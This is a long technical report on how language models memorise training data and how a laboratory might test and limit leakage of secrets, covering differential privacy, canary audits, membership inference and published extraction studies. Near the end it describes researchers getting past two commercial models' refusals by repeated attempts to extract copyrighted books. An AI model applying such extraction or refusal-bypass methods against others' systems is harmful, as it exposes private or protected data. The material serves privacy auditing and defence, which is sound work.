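Fine-tuning needs less computation than pre-training, so researchers have tried fine-tuning larger models with differential privacy. In *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, Catal, Rani and Gall (2025) fine-tuned six open code models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters on data from 25 public Python projects that were newer than the models. Using small adapters, they trained each model once without differential privacy and once at each of ε = 10, 1 and 0.1.

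They then prompted each model with the first half of 3,000 training snippets, collected five answers to each prompt and counted exact and near matches with the second half. They left out snippets that the models could complete before fine-tuning. Even the weakest privacy setting, ε = 10, reduced the extraction rate by about 100% for import statements and about 70% for licences. It reduced the rate by only about 20% for control flow (the conditions and loops that determine what a program does).

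The figure for control flow matters most to a company worried about its methods, because control flow often contains the business logic. But most of these matches were near matches, and a model can produce some of those from general knowledge of programming. The figure for licences is uncertain because only about 21 of the snippets (0.7%) were licences. Stricter settings reduced memorisation slightly further, but the differences between the three settings were not statistically significant.

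Catal and colleagues found no significant loss of coding ability, either on 164 standard programming problems or on 45 problems drawn from the training projects. The private models were slightly worse at predicting unseen code from those projects. With six models and 45 problems, the tests could have missed a moderate loss.

The formal guarantee in this study would do little to protect the laboratory's access code, even at ε = 0.1. Catal and colleagues set δ to one divided by the number of training examples. With about 2 million training tokens, δ must have been roughly one in several thousand, far more than the one-in-a-million chance of guessing the access code. Their training sequences also overlapped, so some lines of source code fell into more than one protected unit. The drop in extraction is still evidence that the method works on source code, but the ε values make the guarantee look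 stronger than it was.

The JetBrains experiment is closer to the laboratory's situation because it used the company's own private code. Grigorenko and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on internal Kotlin code, with ε of about 30, and kept the model for research only. They measured privacy with membership inference, which tries to tell whether a given piece of code was in the training data. Given one training example and one unseen example, the test scored the training example higher 90% of the time for an ordinary fine-tuned model and 61% of the time for the one trained with the privacy limit, compared with 50% for random guessing.

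The private model kept between 70% and 92% of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning, depending on the measure of code quality. But it trained on only 80,000 examples before reaching its privacy limit, while the ordinary model trained on 8 million, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the noise from that of the smaller dataset. At ε = 30, the formula gives no limit on leakage of the access code even if the code appears only once, because the limit disappears once ε exceeds 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million.

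Gong's *PrivCode* reduces the loss of quality by using two models. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trains privately on the sensitive code and then generates new code from public prompts. Software discards programs that don't run or don't fit the prompt, and a larger model trains on the rest in the ordinary way. The larger model has the same guarantee, because anything computed only from the private model's output and public information can't reveal more about the sensitive code than the private model does.

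At ε = 4, one 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 66.5% of a standard set of programming problems, compared with 59.8% after direct private training and 80.5% after ordinary training. Four larger models trained without privacy leaked an average of 15% of the canaries repeated five times and 75% of those repeated 100 times. The same models leaked none when trained with privacy, though each test used only five canaries. The guarantee covers the code and treats the prompts as public, so it would not protect a password that an engineer had typed into a request. Gong's later *PrivCode++* also protects prompts, and no canaries leaked in its tests either.

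These studies measure coding skill, which depends on patterns that occur many times. Private training does more to impair the learning of facts that appear in only a few documents. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on encyclopaedia articles, including some about AI products that appeared after its original training. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of the model's claims about those products that were correct from 32.9% to 37.7%. After private fine-tuning at ε = 8, the figure was 31.6%, so the model had apparently learned nothing about them.

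In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained the small GPT-2 model on invented facts. With ε at 13 or below, the model failed to learn a fact even after 900 appearances. The threshold would be different in a large model with large batches, but the result is consistent with the others. Private training on internal data would probably teach the laboratory's model the conventions that engineers use every day, but it would be much worse at teaching a fact that appears in only a few sessions.

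### Combining two models

A company that lets people see only a model's answers may not need a privacy guarantee that covers the weights. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes DP-SGD as mismatched to this setting, because it defends against someone who holds the weights, while a deployed model exposes only its outputs. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, 2026) offers a guarantee for the outputs alone.

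One method splits the fine-tuning data into two halves and trains a separate model on each. When generating text, the system weights each possible next token by the lower of the two models' probabilities. If a secret appears in only one half, the model trained on the other half will usually give it a low probability, which limits how likely the system is to output it.

For example, suppose the vocabulary is just the ten digits and the access code appears in only one half of the data. The model trained on that half gives each correct digit a probability of 0.91 and each wrong digit 0.01. The model trained on the other half gives every digit 0.1.

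The system first divides each probability by the geometric mean of that model's ten probabilities, which shows how likely each digit is relative to a typical one. In the model that saw the code, the result is 58 for the correct digit and 0.64 for each wrong one, while in the other model it is 1 for every digit. The system then takes the lower of the two values for each digit, which is 1 for the correct digit and 0.64 for the rest. Rescaling these to add up to 1 gives the correct digit a probability of 0.15.

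The chance of producing all six digits is then about 11 in a million, compared with 57% for the model that saw the code. An older method, which takes the lower of the two ordinary probabilities, would give each correct digit a probability of 0.53 and the whole code a probability of about 2%.

Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, and fine-tuning slightly shifts the probabilities of nearly all of them. Segal and colleagues therefore add a smoothing step before the comparison. For each model, the system keeps the ten tokens whose changes matter most and resets the others to their values before fine-tuning.

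Segal and colleagues prove a limit on how much more probable the combined system can make a token than the model that never saw the secret. In a test on mathematics abstracts, the main term in this limit was a factor of at most 1.004 for 99% of prompts. The full limit also contains a correction, which they expect to be small for most prompts. The factors multiply from one token to the next, so the limit is weaker for long texts.

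The proof assumes that, for every secret, at least one of the two models was trained on neither the secret nor anything equivalent in meaning. If both halves of the training data contain the access code, both models give each digit of the code a probability of 0.91, and the combined system produces the code 57% of the time. Segal and colleagues suggest putting similar records in the same half. They also cite earlier work in which related methods gave comparable protection when up to a third of the data overlapped.

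The experiments trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 3,000 examples each, usually for 50 passes to encourage memorisation. Some of the data paired invented names with ten-digit identity numbers. Given a name, a single fine-tuned model produced the full identity number 73% of the time, while the combined system did so less than 0.1% of the time. The average exposure of canaries, a score in bits for how highly a model ranks them, fell from 28 to 1.4, the same as for canaries that were never in the data.

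Protection for ordinary code was weaker. Given the start of a training example, the single model predicted the next token correctly 84% of the time and the combined system 60%. The single model was correct 51% of the time on unseen code, so the combined system still did somewhat better on its training data. The method did not make the models less useful. Accuracy on unseen code rose from 67% to 72%, perhaps because the combined system draws on twice as much data as the single model. However, generating each token requires running three models, including the original.

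### Credentials, source files and insights

Differential privacy still applies if a thief steals the weights, but the combined system then gives no protection, because the thief can run the model trained on the secret without the rest of the system. The table compares the two methods for the laboratory's data, using VaultGemma's values for differential privacy.

| Secret | Differential privacy | Two combined models |
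|---|---|---|
| Access code in one sequence | At most about 7 in a million | Close to guessing, for someone who sees only outputs |
| Access code in 160 files | No limit | The same protection if one half holds every copy, but none if both halves have it |
| Source file of about 10,000 tokens | Limits exact copying of the whole file, but not inferences about its contents | Limits copying if the other half has no similar file |
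| Finding explained in many documents | No limit | None if both halves explain it |

The formula used for the access code also applies to the source file. A file that fills ten sequences can raise the probability of an outcome by a factor of e²⁰, or 485 million. That allows an attacker to work out almost anything with few possible answers, such as which of five methods the file uses. The probability of reproducing all 10,000 tokens by chance is so small that it remains negligible even when multiplied by this factor, so delta sets the limit, at a little under 1%. For files longer than about 12,000 tokens, there is no longer any limit.

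The combined system can protect credentials that the laboratory knows about. The laboratory can search for the access code and put all 160 files that contain it in the same half. However, masking the code in those files would take less work and would protect the weights too. The system is more useful for secrets that nobody has found, provided that all copies of a secret happen to fall in one half. Grouping the data by project would make that more likely.

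Neither method protects the research finding if many documents explain it, because both treat it as general knowledge and let the model learn it. The laboratory could put every document that mentions the finding in one half, but the combined system would then mostly ignore it, much as if the laboratory had left it out. A model that has learned the finding well enough to use it can also explain it to someone who asks, and no way of training avoids that.

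### Results at larger scale

No published study has shown either method working at the scale of leading models. VaultGemma has 1 billion parameters, a hundredth as many as the invented laboratory's model. The private code models had at most 13 billion, and their training updated only small adapters. Segal and colleagues used 6,000 examples and regard their method as a defence for fine-tuning, leaving pre-training to future work.

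Computation is a bigger problem than the amount of data, since VaultGemma was trained on 13 trillion tokens, far more than the laboratory's one trillion. VaultGemma's training ran for 100,000 steps of about 518,000 sequences each. That is roughly 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes through the data. At six operations per parameter for each token, the training took about 3 × 10²³ operations. The laboratory's whole mid-training run would take about twice that, 6 × 10²³, for a model 100 times as large.

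Sinha and colleagues predicted VaultGemma's final training loss to within 1% from smaller runs, so a laboratory could estimate how much quality a large private run would lose before paying for it. For now, private fine-tuning on a small, deduplicated set of employee conversations is more realistic, but it would leave the trillion tokens of mid-training data without a formal guarantee.

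## Testing the trained model for memorised data

Some secrets will remain in the training data after cleaning, and nobody has shown that private training works at the invented laboratory's scale. The laboratory therefore has to test the finished model. It has an advantage over most attackers because it holds both the weights and the training data. It can prompt the model with the exact words that came before a secret and calculate the probability the model assigns to the secret.

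### Canaries and exposure

A company can plant canaries in the training data and measure how well the model memorises them. This lets it test for memorisation even if it doesn't know what secrets the data contains. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced this method. To make a canary, the tester writes a sentence with a gap, such as "The door code for server room 4 is", fills the gap with a random value and adds the sentence to the training data. Because the value is random, only memorisation can make the model systematically assign it a higher probability than other possible values.

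After training, the tester calculates how probable the model finds every value that could have filled the gap, and ranks them from most to least probable. The canary's exposure is

exposure = log₂(number of possible values) − log₂(rank of the canary)

A six-digit code has a million possible values. A canary with rank 1 has the maximum exposure, 19.9 bits. At rank 1,000 the exposure is about 10 bits. Someone who tried codes from most to least likely according to the model would then reach the right one on the 1,000th guess, compared with about the 500,000th when guessing at random.

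Jagielski (2023) calculates in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* that even if a model has memorised nothing, canaries will have an average exposure of about 1.4 and a median of 1, and a quarter will score above 2. One canary with an exposure of 3 is therefore weak evidence of memorisation, but a median of 3 across 64 canaries would be hard to explain by chance.

A secret can have high exposure even when users are unlikely to see it. Suppose the model gives the true code a probability of three in a million and every other code a lower probability. The exposure is 19.9 bits, but a user would need about 231,000 attempts to have an even chance of seeing the code. A thief with the weights could rank all the codes and find the true one within minutes. An audit should therefore report exposure and probability separately.

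Scoring a million codes takes little compute, but some canaries have too many possible values to score them all. The tester can then compare the canary with a random sample of those values. If the canary scores better than all 1,000 values in a sample, its exposure is probably around 10 or more, but the tester can't tell from the sample how much more. Carlini and colleagues estimated higher exposures by fitting a curve to the sampled scores and extending it.

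The researchers also used canaries to audit a commercial model trained on private data, a kind of audit that companies rarely describe in public. The model was Google's Smart Compose, which suggests the next words of an email and was trained on the emails of millions of users. The researchers inserted canaries of random words between 1 and 10,000 times among a billion word sequences. They found no sign that the model had memorised a canary inserted once, and 10,000 copies raised exposure only to 10. Smart Compose used an older type of model, much smaller than today's language models, so these results are weak evidence of how much the laboratory's model memorises, but the same procedure would work on it.

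Canaries can also reveal a mistake in private training. Jagielski shows that if each canary appears once, the privacy parameter ε must be at least

ln 2 × (median exposure − 1)

If the laboratory believed it had trained with ε = 2 but found a median exposure of 6, the formula would give a minimum ε of 3.5, so the training program would probably contain an error. For canaries that appear eight times, the tester divides the result by eight. A real audit also has to allow for sampling error.

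### How to repeat and place canaries

Canaries should resemble the secrets they stand for. The laboratory could write some as lines in configuration files and others as commands typed by an agent, and insert separate groups into the training data 1, 4, 16 and 64 times. The results would show roughly how many times a real password could appear in the data before the model memorised it.

As in the email experiment described earlier, the result depends on whether the prompt shows the canary's code. When Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model to sort bank customers' queries, the median exposure of hidden four-digit codes reached its maximum of 13.3 by 16 appearances. The median for visible codes was still below 1.2 after 64 appearances, so an audit that planted only visible codes would have found almost no memorisation.

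One recommended test is to prompt the model with each canary's code shown, hidden and replaced by another code. A model that outputs the replacement is copying from the prompt, and a model that gives the original code when the prompt hides it has memorised that code.

Whether a model memorises early or late canaries more strongly depends on how the learning rate changes during training. With a constant learning rate, canaries that appeared eight times had a median exposure of 3.7 if they came in the first fifth of training and 13.3 if they came in the last fifth. When the learning rate fell during training, the medians were 8.8 for early canaries and 1.3 for late ones. If the laboratory's learning rate falls towards the end of mid-training, placing canaries only at the end could make the model look safe.

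Because canaries can raise each other's exposure, the laboratory could train small models with different sets of canaries before choosing a set for the full run.

### Continuing a training record

Canaries measure how readily a model memorises secrets of a certain kind. A tester can check whether the model has memorised a particular real record by prompting it with the start of the record and seeing whether it produces the rest, as in the extraction test described earlier. Researchers running this prefix test often use 50 tokens as the prompt and the next 50 as the target. For the access code, the prompt would be the lines before it in the configuration file, and the target would be the six digits.

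Most published tests use greedy decoding, which makes only one attempt per record. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can miss a memorised passage. The researchers gave a 12-billion-parameter model the first 50 tokens of a training text. The model ranked each of the next 36 correct tokens as most likely, but ranked the 37th second, so greedy decoding picked the wrong token there and never returned to the text. With sampling, the model produced the whole passage in 16.2% of attempts.

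A better test allows for repeated attempts, using the earlier formula for the chance of at least one success in n attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the chance of success in one. To find how many attempts give a chance q of success, the tester rearranges it:

n = log(1 − q) / log(1 − p)

If a model has a probability p of 0.001 of reproducing a passage in one attempt, 693 attempts give a 50% chance of extracting it at least once, and 2,302 give a 90% chance. The tester can calculate p by running the model once over the true text, without making these attempts. Hayes and colleagues checked this calculation against 1,000 real samples for each of 250 passages, and the results matched. *PrivacyGuard* (2025) describes auditing software that includes this repeated-attempt test.

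Greedy decoding can miss most of the data that a model would reveal under repeated sampling. In a test on 10,000 Enron emails, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% from a 2.8-billion-parameter model, while sampling could extract up to 9.04% with no limit on attempts. Greedy decoding can also rank models wrongly. Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding but less under repeated sampling. A laboratory that used greedy decoding to compare two training methods might therefore choose the one that leaks more.

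### Near-verbatim matches

A copied document can differ from the original by a space or a comma and still reveal everything in it. Testers therefore often count the edits needed to turn the model's output into the true text, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, allowed up to five edits in 50 tokens. They tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data:

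| Test | Exact matches | Matches within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy attempt | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Chance of at least 1 in 1,000 per sampled attempt | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Both changes to the test affect the measured rate, and together they raise it more than fourfold. Articles written after the model was trained produced almost no matches on any of these tests, so the matches under the looser rule were not simply common phrasing.

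Near matches take more work to measure because there are so many of them. Replacing two tokens in a 50-token passage can produce more than a trillion variants, and estimating their total probability by sampling may take 100,000 attempts per passage. Cooper and colleagues instead used beam search, which extends several continuations at once and keeps the 20 most probable at each step. The total probability of the near matches it finds is a minimum for the true risk, and the search takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples.

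In one test on *The Great Gatsby*, this method found 1,606 passages that Llama 2 70B could reproduce nearly word for word but that exact matching had missed. For 80% of them, the sampling rule made an exact copy impossible. Some differences were as small as the spacing around a dash.

A test that allows up to five edits suits documents and source files. The six-digit access code still needs an exact match, because an output with five wrong digits could pass the looser test.

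### Code that does the same job

Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, a study at Meta, tested for functional memorisation by running the code that models wrote. They compared a target model, which had trained on a function, with a reference model that had not had the same exposure to it. They counted a function as functionally memorised if it met three conditions:

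- The target model's version behaved like the original on at least 80% of test inputs.
- Its text was different enough to score below 0.75 on BLEU, a measure of shared short runs of tokens.
- The reference model's version did not behave like the original.

The study tested four open models: OLMo-3 with 32 and 7 billion parameters, StarCoder with 15 billion and CrystalCoder with 7 billion. The reference was usually an earlier checkpoint of the same model. For OLMo-3 it was the checkpoint from just before mid-training, the stage at which the laboratory adds its internal data, so the study covers that stage but uses public code instead of internal data.

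Most functions in public code are routine, so Meeus and colleagues used a language model to select the 7% to 10% containing logic an owner might want to protect, such as pricing rules. They tested up to 5,000 of these from each dataset, covering Python, Java, C, Rust and Go for OLMo-3 and Python for the other two models. Each model was given a function's name and inputs and up to 250 tokens of preceding context, but no written description of what the function did. It then generated the rest of the function with greedy decoding.

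Real functions can seldom run without other files, databases or online services. The researchers had an AI coding agent, Claude Code, build substitutes for these dependencies and design ten test inputs for each function. The agent ran all three versions of the function and compared everything an outside program could observe, including returned values, errors and files written. A test counted only if at least eight inputs worked, they ran 80% of the original's lines, and they produced at least two different results. The agent met these conditions for about 90% of functions, or 80% of those in Rust. Without an agent, the best automated method succeeded on 12.8% of one set of Python functions.

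The larger OLMo-3 model had functionally memorised 1.0% to 3.4% of the selected functions, the smaller one 0.7% to 2.8%, and StarCoder and CrystalCoder 0.3% to 0.5%. In one example, a training function contained fixed values for particular cities. The target model wrote a differently structured function that gave the same results on 80% of the inputs, while the reference model's version matched on none.

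For the larger OLMo-3 model, text matching missed 92.2% of the functions that the execution test flagged. Of the functions whose text closely matched the originals, 66.9% did not behave like them. A company that trains on its own code therefore needs both tests.

Running the code took between two and five minutes per function on average, so a company with millions of functions would need a faster first check. The best one used a language model to judge whether two functions did the same thing. It caught 68% of the functions that behaved alike and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. Text measures caught at most 29% at the same false alarm rate. About 2% of functions in this test behaved alike, and at that rate 10,000 functions would produce about 134 correct flags and 98 false ones, few enough to check by running the code.

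When a model reproduced a function's behaviour but not its text, the training data contained an average of 83 functions with similar meaning but different wording. When it reproduced neither, the average was 14. This suggests that removing textual duplicates from the training data won't prevent functional memorisation, although the study did not train a model with the similar functions removed.

The main weakness is the reference model. OLMo-3 trained on much more than the tested functions during mid-training, so it may have got some of them right because it had become better at programming in general. Two models will also differ on some functions by chance. An auditor could estimate both effects by running the same comparison on functions that neither model had seen.

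The execution test is also strict about numbers. Suppose the model reproduced the laboratory's learning-rate function with 0.0030 instead of 0.0031. The two versions would agree only at step zero, where both return zero, so the test would probably report no match, even though a competitor would have learned almost everything the function contained.

### Membership inference

JetBrains used membership inference to test whether its private training had hidden which code was in the training data. A simple method measures how well the model predicts a record, assuming that models are better at predicting text they were trained on. Stronger methods compare the result with another model's, because some text is easy for any model to predict.

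Membership inference can show that a research note was in the training data, but it doesn't reveal the note's contents to an outsider, because the tester has to supply the whole text to run the test. Someone who has only a guess at the text may learn from a positive result that the guess is right. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) studies attacks that combine extraction with membership inference by generating many candidate texts and using membership inference to pick out the real ones.

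The laboratory already knows which records it trained on, so it uses membership inference in its audit to measure how strong a trace each record left in the model, even if the model doesn't reproduce that record.

Traces of pre-training data are often weak. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested one of the strongest methods for detecting training records on models with up to 1 billion parameters. Given one training record and one unseen record, the method gave the training record the higher score less than 70% of the time in practical settings, compared with 50% for guessing. Fine-tuning can leave much clearer traces. The method in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) compares a fine-tuned model with the original at the tokens the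 fine-tuned model gets wrong. It identified 83% of the training records for a small GPT-2 model fine-tuned on news articles, while wrongly flagging 1% of other records.

Even at that accuracy, most of the flagged records can be false alarms. If an attacker tests 10,000 candidate records and 100 of them were in the training data, the method will correctly flag about 83 and wrongly flag about 99. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the detection rate at a low false-alarm rate, along with how many flagged records would actually be training data if a stated share of the candidates were.

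*Leak It* (2026) warns that an average score can also hide the records that matter most. If a model had memorised ten of 10,000 records perfectly and had no trace of the others, a training record would score higher than an unseen one 50.05% of the time, almost the same as the 50% expected from guessing. The laboratory should therefore examine its highest-scoring records individually.

### Controls that rule out guessing

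To measure how often the model completes text it has never seen, the laboratory needs unseen records of the same kind as the training data. The easiest way to get them is to set aside a random sample of research sessions before training. The newest sessions would be a worse choice because they may involve different tools and projects, so the comparison could mix the effects of training with those of the newer subject matter.

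Hayes and colleagues compared Enron emails with messages their model had not seen in training. Over many attempts, the model could produce more than 5% of the Enron emails but less than 1% of the unseen messages. However, the unseen messages came from a spam collection, and office emails may be easier to predict than spam, so unseen office emails would have made a better control.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues show how to turn such a comparison into a rule. The tester scores the unseen records and sets a threshold, for example at the highest of their scores. With 999 unseen records, a further unseen record of the same kind has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring above that threshold. If the laboratory then tests 100,000 training records, it should still expect up to about 100 false positives.

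Unseen records can contain training data by accident. Cooper and colleagues used a recent novel as a control for *The Hunger Games*, and found that the novel quoted Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly seen. A research session that the laboratory set aside may likewise contain a configuration file that appears in the training data. If the tester doesn't remove the file, the threshold will be too high and the audit will miss memorised records.

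The same control shows when a prompt, rather than memorisation, accounts for the output. Some tests use software to search for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen text. Cooper and colleagues used this method to make Llama 2 13B produce a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. They could also make it produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, years after the model was trained. With enough searching, a tester might make the laboratory's model output any access code, so getting it to output the real one would not show that it had memorised that code.

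The second kind of control is a model trained without the data. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* describes target and control runs of the last stage of OLMo 2's training, followed by the same tuning, so that both models can score each document at the same step. A second full run would double the laboratory's training cost. The checkpoint from before mid-training is a free alternative, but it differs from the final model in everything learned since then.

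The access code usually needs neither kind of control, because it can be compared with the other 999,999 codes. The earlier checkpoint can still show whether the model already assigned the code a higher probability than the others, as it might if the digits formed a well-known date.

### Testing for an insight with no fixed wording

The laboratory's finding about training has no list of alternatives to rank and no exact text to match. Searching for similar meanings helps, but it can't distinguish a memorised idea from an ordinary one. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) reports that a method for suppressing copied text in a small model reduced exact copying, but the share of outputs that were close in meaning without being exact copies, which exact matching would miss, rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. Some of that similarity may have been legitimate.

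Asking the model questions is a more direct test. *FictionalQA* uses questions about invented documents to measure whether models have learned facts from them. The laboratory could ask its model 200 times how to improve a training run, without hinting at the finding, and do the same with a model trained without the internal data. Researchers who don't know which model wrote which answer would then count the answers that contain the finding. If it appeared in 30 answers from the first model and 4 from the second, training on internal data would be the likely cause of the difference.

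The comparison depends on the second model being equally capable. The checkpoint from before mid-training may have learned less about AI research in general, and so be less likely to infer the finding. The laboratory could avoid this problem by testing many findings in one training run, for example by taking 40 findings and removing every document about 20 of them, chosen at random. If the trained model later output 10 of the findings left in the training data and 2 of those removed, greater general ability could not easily explain the difference. But the model would lose the benefit of the 20 removed findings, so it may be better to run this experiment on a smaller trial model.

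Invented findings could serve as canaries. Staff might make up a training tool, pick its best setting at random from 16 equally plausible values, and describe this finding in different words across several documents. After training, they would ask the model which of the 16 settings is best. With 20 such tools, guessing would give one or two correct answers on average, so ten correct answers would be strong evidence that the model learns findings of this kind. Meeus and colleagues suggest developing similar canaries for the behaviour of code, but leave this to future work.

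These tests can show that a model has memorised a finding, but their questions may fail to reveal it. The finding might shape the training code the model writes but never appear in its conversations. The laboratory should therefore also give the model realistic programming tasks and check whether its code uses the finding.

### What an audit report should state

An audit's result depends on choices that a reader can't infer from a single leakage rate. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend stating what information the model had during training and testing, where the canaries appeared, and how the learning rate changed. The table gives example entries for the laboratory's report.

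| What to state | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Final weights after all fine-tuning, and the checkpoint after mid-training |
| Records | 3,000 random training sequences, and every passage the inventory labels high-risk |
| Canaries | 64 six-digit codes at each of 1, 4, 16 and 64 copies, spread evenly through a run with a falling learning rate |
| Prompts and attempts | The preceding 50 tokens, with probabilities calculated directly, and 200 answers to each open question |
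| Matching rules | Exact for codes, up to five edits in 50 tokens for text, same behaviour on 80% of inputs for functions |
| Controls | 999 unseen research sessions, and the checkpoint from before mid-training |
| Results | Median and highest exposure for each group, the probability of the access code, and the number of records above the threshold |
| Not tested | Prompts found by automated search, and further fine-tuning by customers |

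The test report should give separate results for each class of secret. A model that reproduces 1% of its training passages may be harmless if those passages are all software licences, but dangerous if one of them contains a working password. The report also needs protection, because an attacker could use its prompts and results to find memorised secrets.

A model may have memorised a great deal of data even if testing a sample finds none. If none of 3,000 random training sequences is extractable, the laboratory can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 0.1%. But in a training set of a trillion tokens, divided into sequences of 1,000 tokens, 0.1% is a million sequences that could still be extractable. Testing every passage labelled high-risk reduces this problem, but only for secrets that the inventory includes.

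The result also holds only for the prompts and decoding methods in the test. The access code may have a probability of one in a million after the words in the configuration file but be more likely after the words in an agent's notes. Adding noise to the weights or training the model further can bring back text that the model would not produce before. The laboratory can accurately report that its methods did not extract the code, but it can't conclude that the weights don't contain it. It should repeat the audit whenever it trains the model further.

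## What extraction studies have recovered

What outsiders can recover from a model depends on their access, which usually excludes its weights and training records. Researchers have extracted data using ordinary customer accounts, parts of the training data they already had, and models they fine-tuned themselves. Nearly everything they recovered was also public, because they needed a copy of the text to confirm it was real.

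### Prompts and answers only

OpenAI trained Codex, the model behind the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, on public code from GitHub. In *CodexLeaks*, Niu, Mirza and colleagues (2023) gave Codex the beginnings of records that would normally contain personal data and let it complete them. About 8% of the prompts, 43 in all, produced personal data that the researchers could trace to code on GitHub. When a prompt named one person, the model sometimes gave the details of another person whose data was closely connected to theirs in the training code.

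Niu and colleagues did not have the training data, so they searched GitHub for suspicious outputs and checked the results by hand. They prioritised outputs with few search results, since a string that appears in many places is unlikely to be secret. When a search returned nothing, they could not tell whether the model had invented the output or the owner had since deleted the file. This method would not work for private code, because it does not appear in public searches.

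Also in 2023, another team used a simple, repetitive prompt to make ChatGPT output training data word for word. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains that the team ruled out chance by counting only outputs of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched a large collection of text that OpenAI had probably used for training. The longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters. The prompt was unrelated to the output, so an attacker could not have used it to look for a particular secret.

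In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models. They gave each model only the first sentence or two of a book, asked it to continue, and then kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied straight away. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a known method of repeated attempts to get past the refusals. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book.

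The table shows their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Attempts to get past the refusal | Cost of the continuation requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | 258 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | None needed | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | None needed | $8.16 |
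| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | 5,179 | $1.37 |

Ahmed and colleagues chose different settings for each model to recover as much as they could, and mostly report the best single run, so these figures don't show which model had memorised the most. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. The researchers recovered more when they started again from the beginning of each chapter and repeated any request the model refused. The 4% therefore reflects the model's refusals as well as its memory.

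Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, even though the researchers had mainly picked books that an open model was known to have memorised. For one of the 13 books, the romance novel *The Duchess War*, extraction failed at the first request with every model. It failed at the same point for a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended, which suggests that the method detects memorised text rather than good guesses.

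The strict count misses other kinds of leak. GPT-4.1 reproduced no qualifying passage from *A Game of Thrones*, but it wrote new scenes with the book's characters and plot. That may matter less than copying for a novel, but an accurate retelling of the laboratory's finding about training would leak it completely.

Ahmed and colleagues told the four companies about the problem in September 2025, and their procedure still worked on some of the systems three months later. All four models date from 2025, so the results do not show what current services would reveal.

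### Part of the training data in hand

Most companies would train a model on their own code by fine-tuning, because it costs far less than pre-training. In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025) tested how much fine-tuning data someone could extract from a model. They fine-tuned the 3, 7 and 15 billion parameter versions of StarCoder2, an open code model, for three passes each on 20,000 Java files from public repositories. The files' licences had kept them out of StarCoder2's original training data.

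The attacker in this study had 100 tokens from a file and tried to recover the next 50 exactly, in one attempt with greedy decoding. The table shows how often this worked before and after fine-tuning, grouped by how many times the passage occurred in the fine-tuning data.

| Copies of the passage | 3 billion parameters, before | 3 billion, after | 15 billion, before | 15 billion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
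| 1 | 2.4% | 4.9% | 2.3% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 6.5% | 23.7% | 7.5% | 35.2% |
| 3 | 12.2% | 45.1% | 12.7% | 54.4% |
| More than 3 | 26.3% | 63.1% | 30.0% | 60.9% |

In the 15-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning raised the recovery rate by about 5 percentage points for passages that occurred once and 28 points for those that occurred twice.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more prone to leaking fine-tuning data, but their figures support this only for passages with more than three copies. For passages with one to three copies, the largest model leaked the most, which is consistent with the studies of model size described earlier.

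An attacker who had more of the file recovered more of the rest. The largest model completed 61% of the passages with more than three copies when given 100 tokens, and 89% when given 250.

The researchers also sorted about 900 of the passages with three copies by type. The largest model reproduced 69% of the licences, 55% of the dictionaries and similar data structures, 47% of the documentation and 39% of the program logic. The figure for licences is partly due to the models already knowing many of them before fine-tuning. In the smallest model, fine-tuning raised the number of licences recovered from 107 to 185 out of 284, and the number of data structures from at most 13 to 54 out of 117, a larger increase as a share of the total. Developers often keep settings, and sometimes passwords, in such structures. The recovered text included names and email addresses.

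An attacker may know only part of a training example. Fine-tuning data often consists of pairs of instructions and responses, and either half can be the valuable one, such as the doctor's diagnosis in a medical dataset or a detailed specification in a programming dataset. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Li and Wang, 2025) considers an attacker who has some of one half and wants the other. In the experiments, the attacker had 25%, 50% or 75% of one half, or a simplified version of its meaning. The attacker could query models with at least 7 billion parameters and see the probabilities of the tokens they generated. Thirteen of the 14 commercial services the researchers checked provided these probabilities or planned to.

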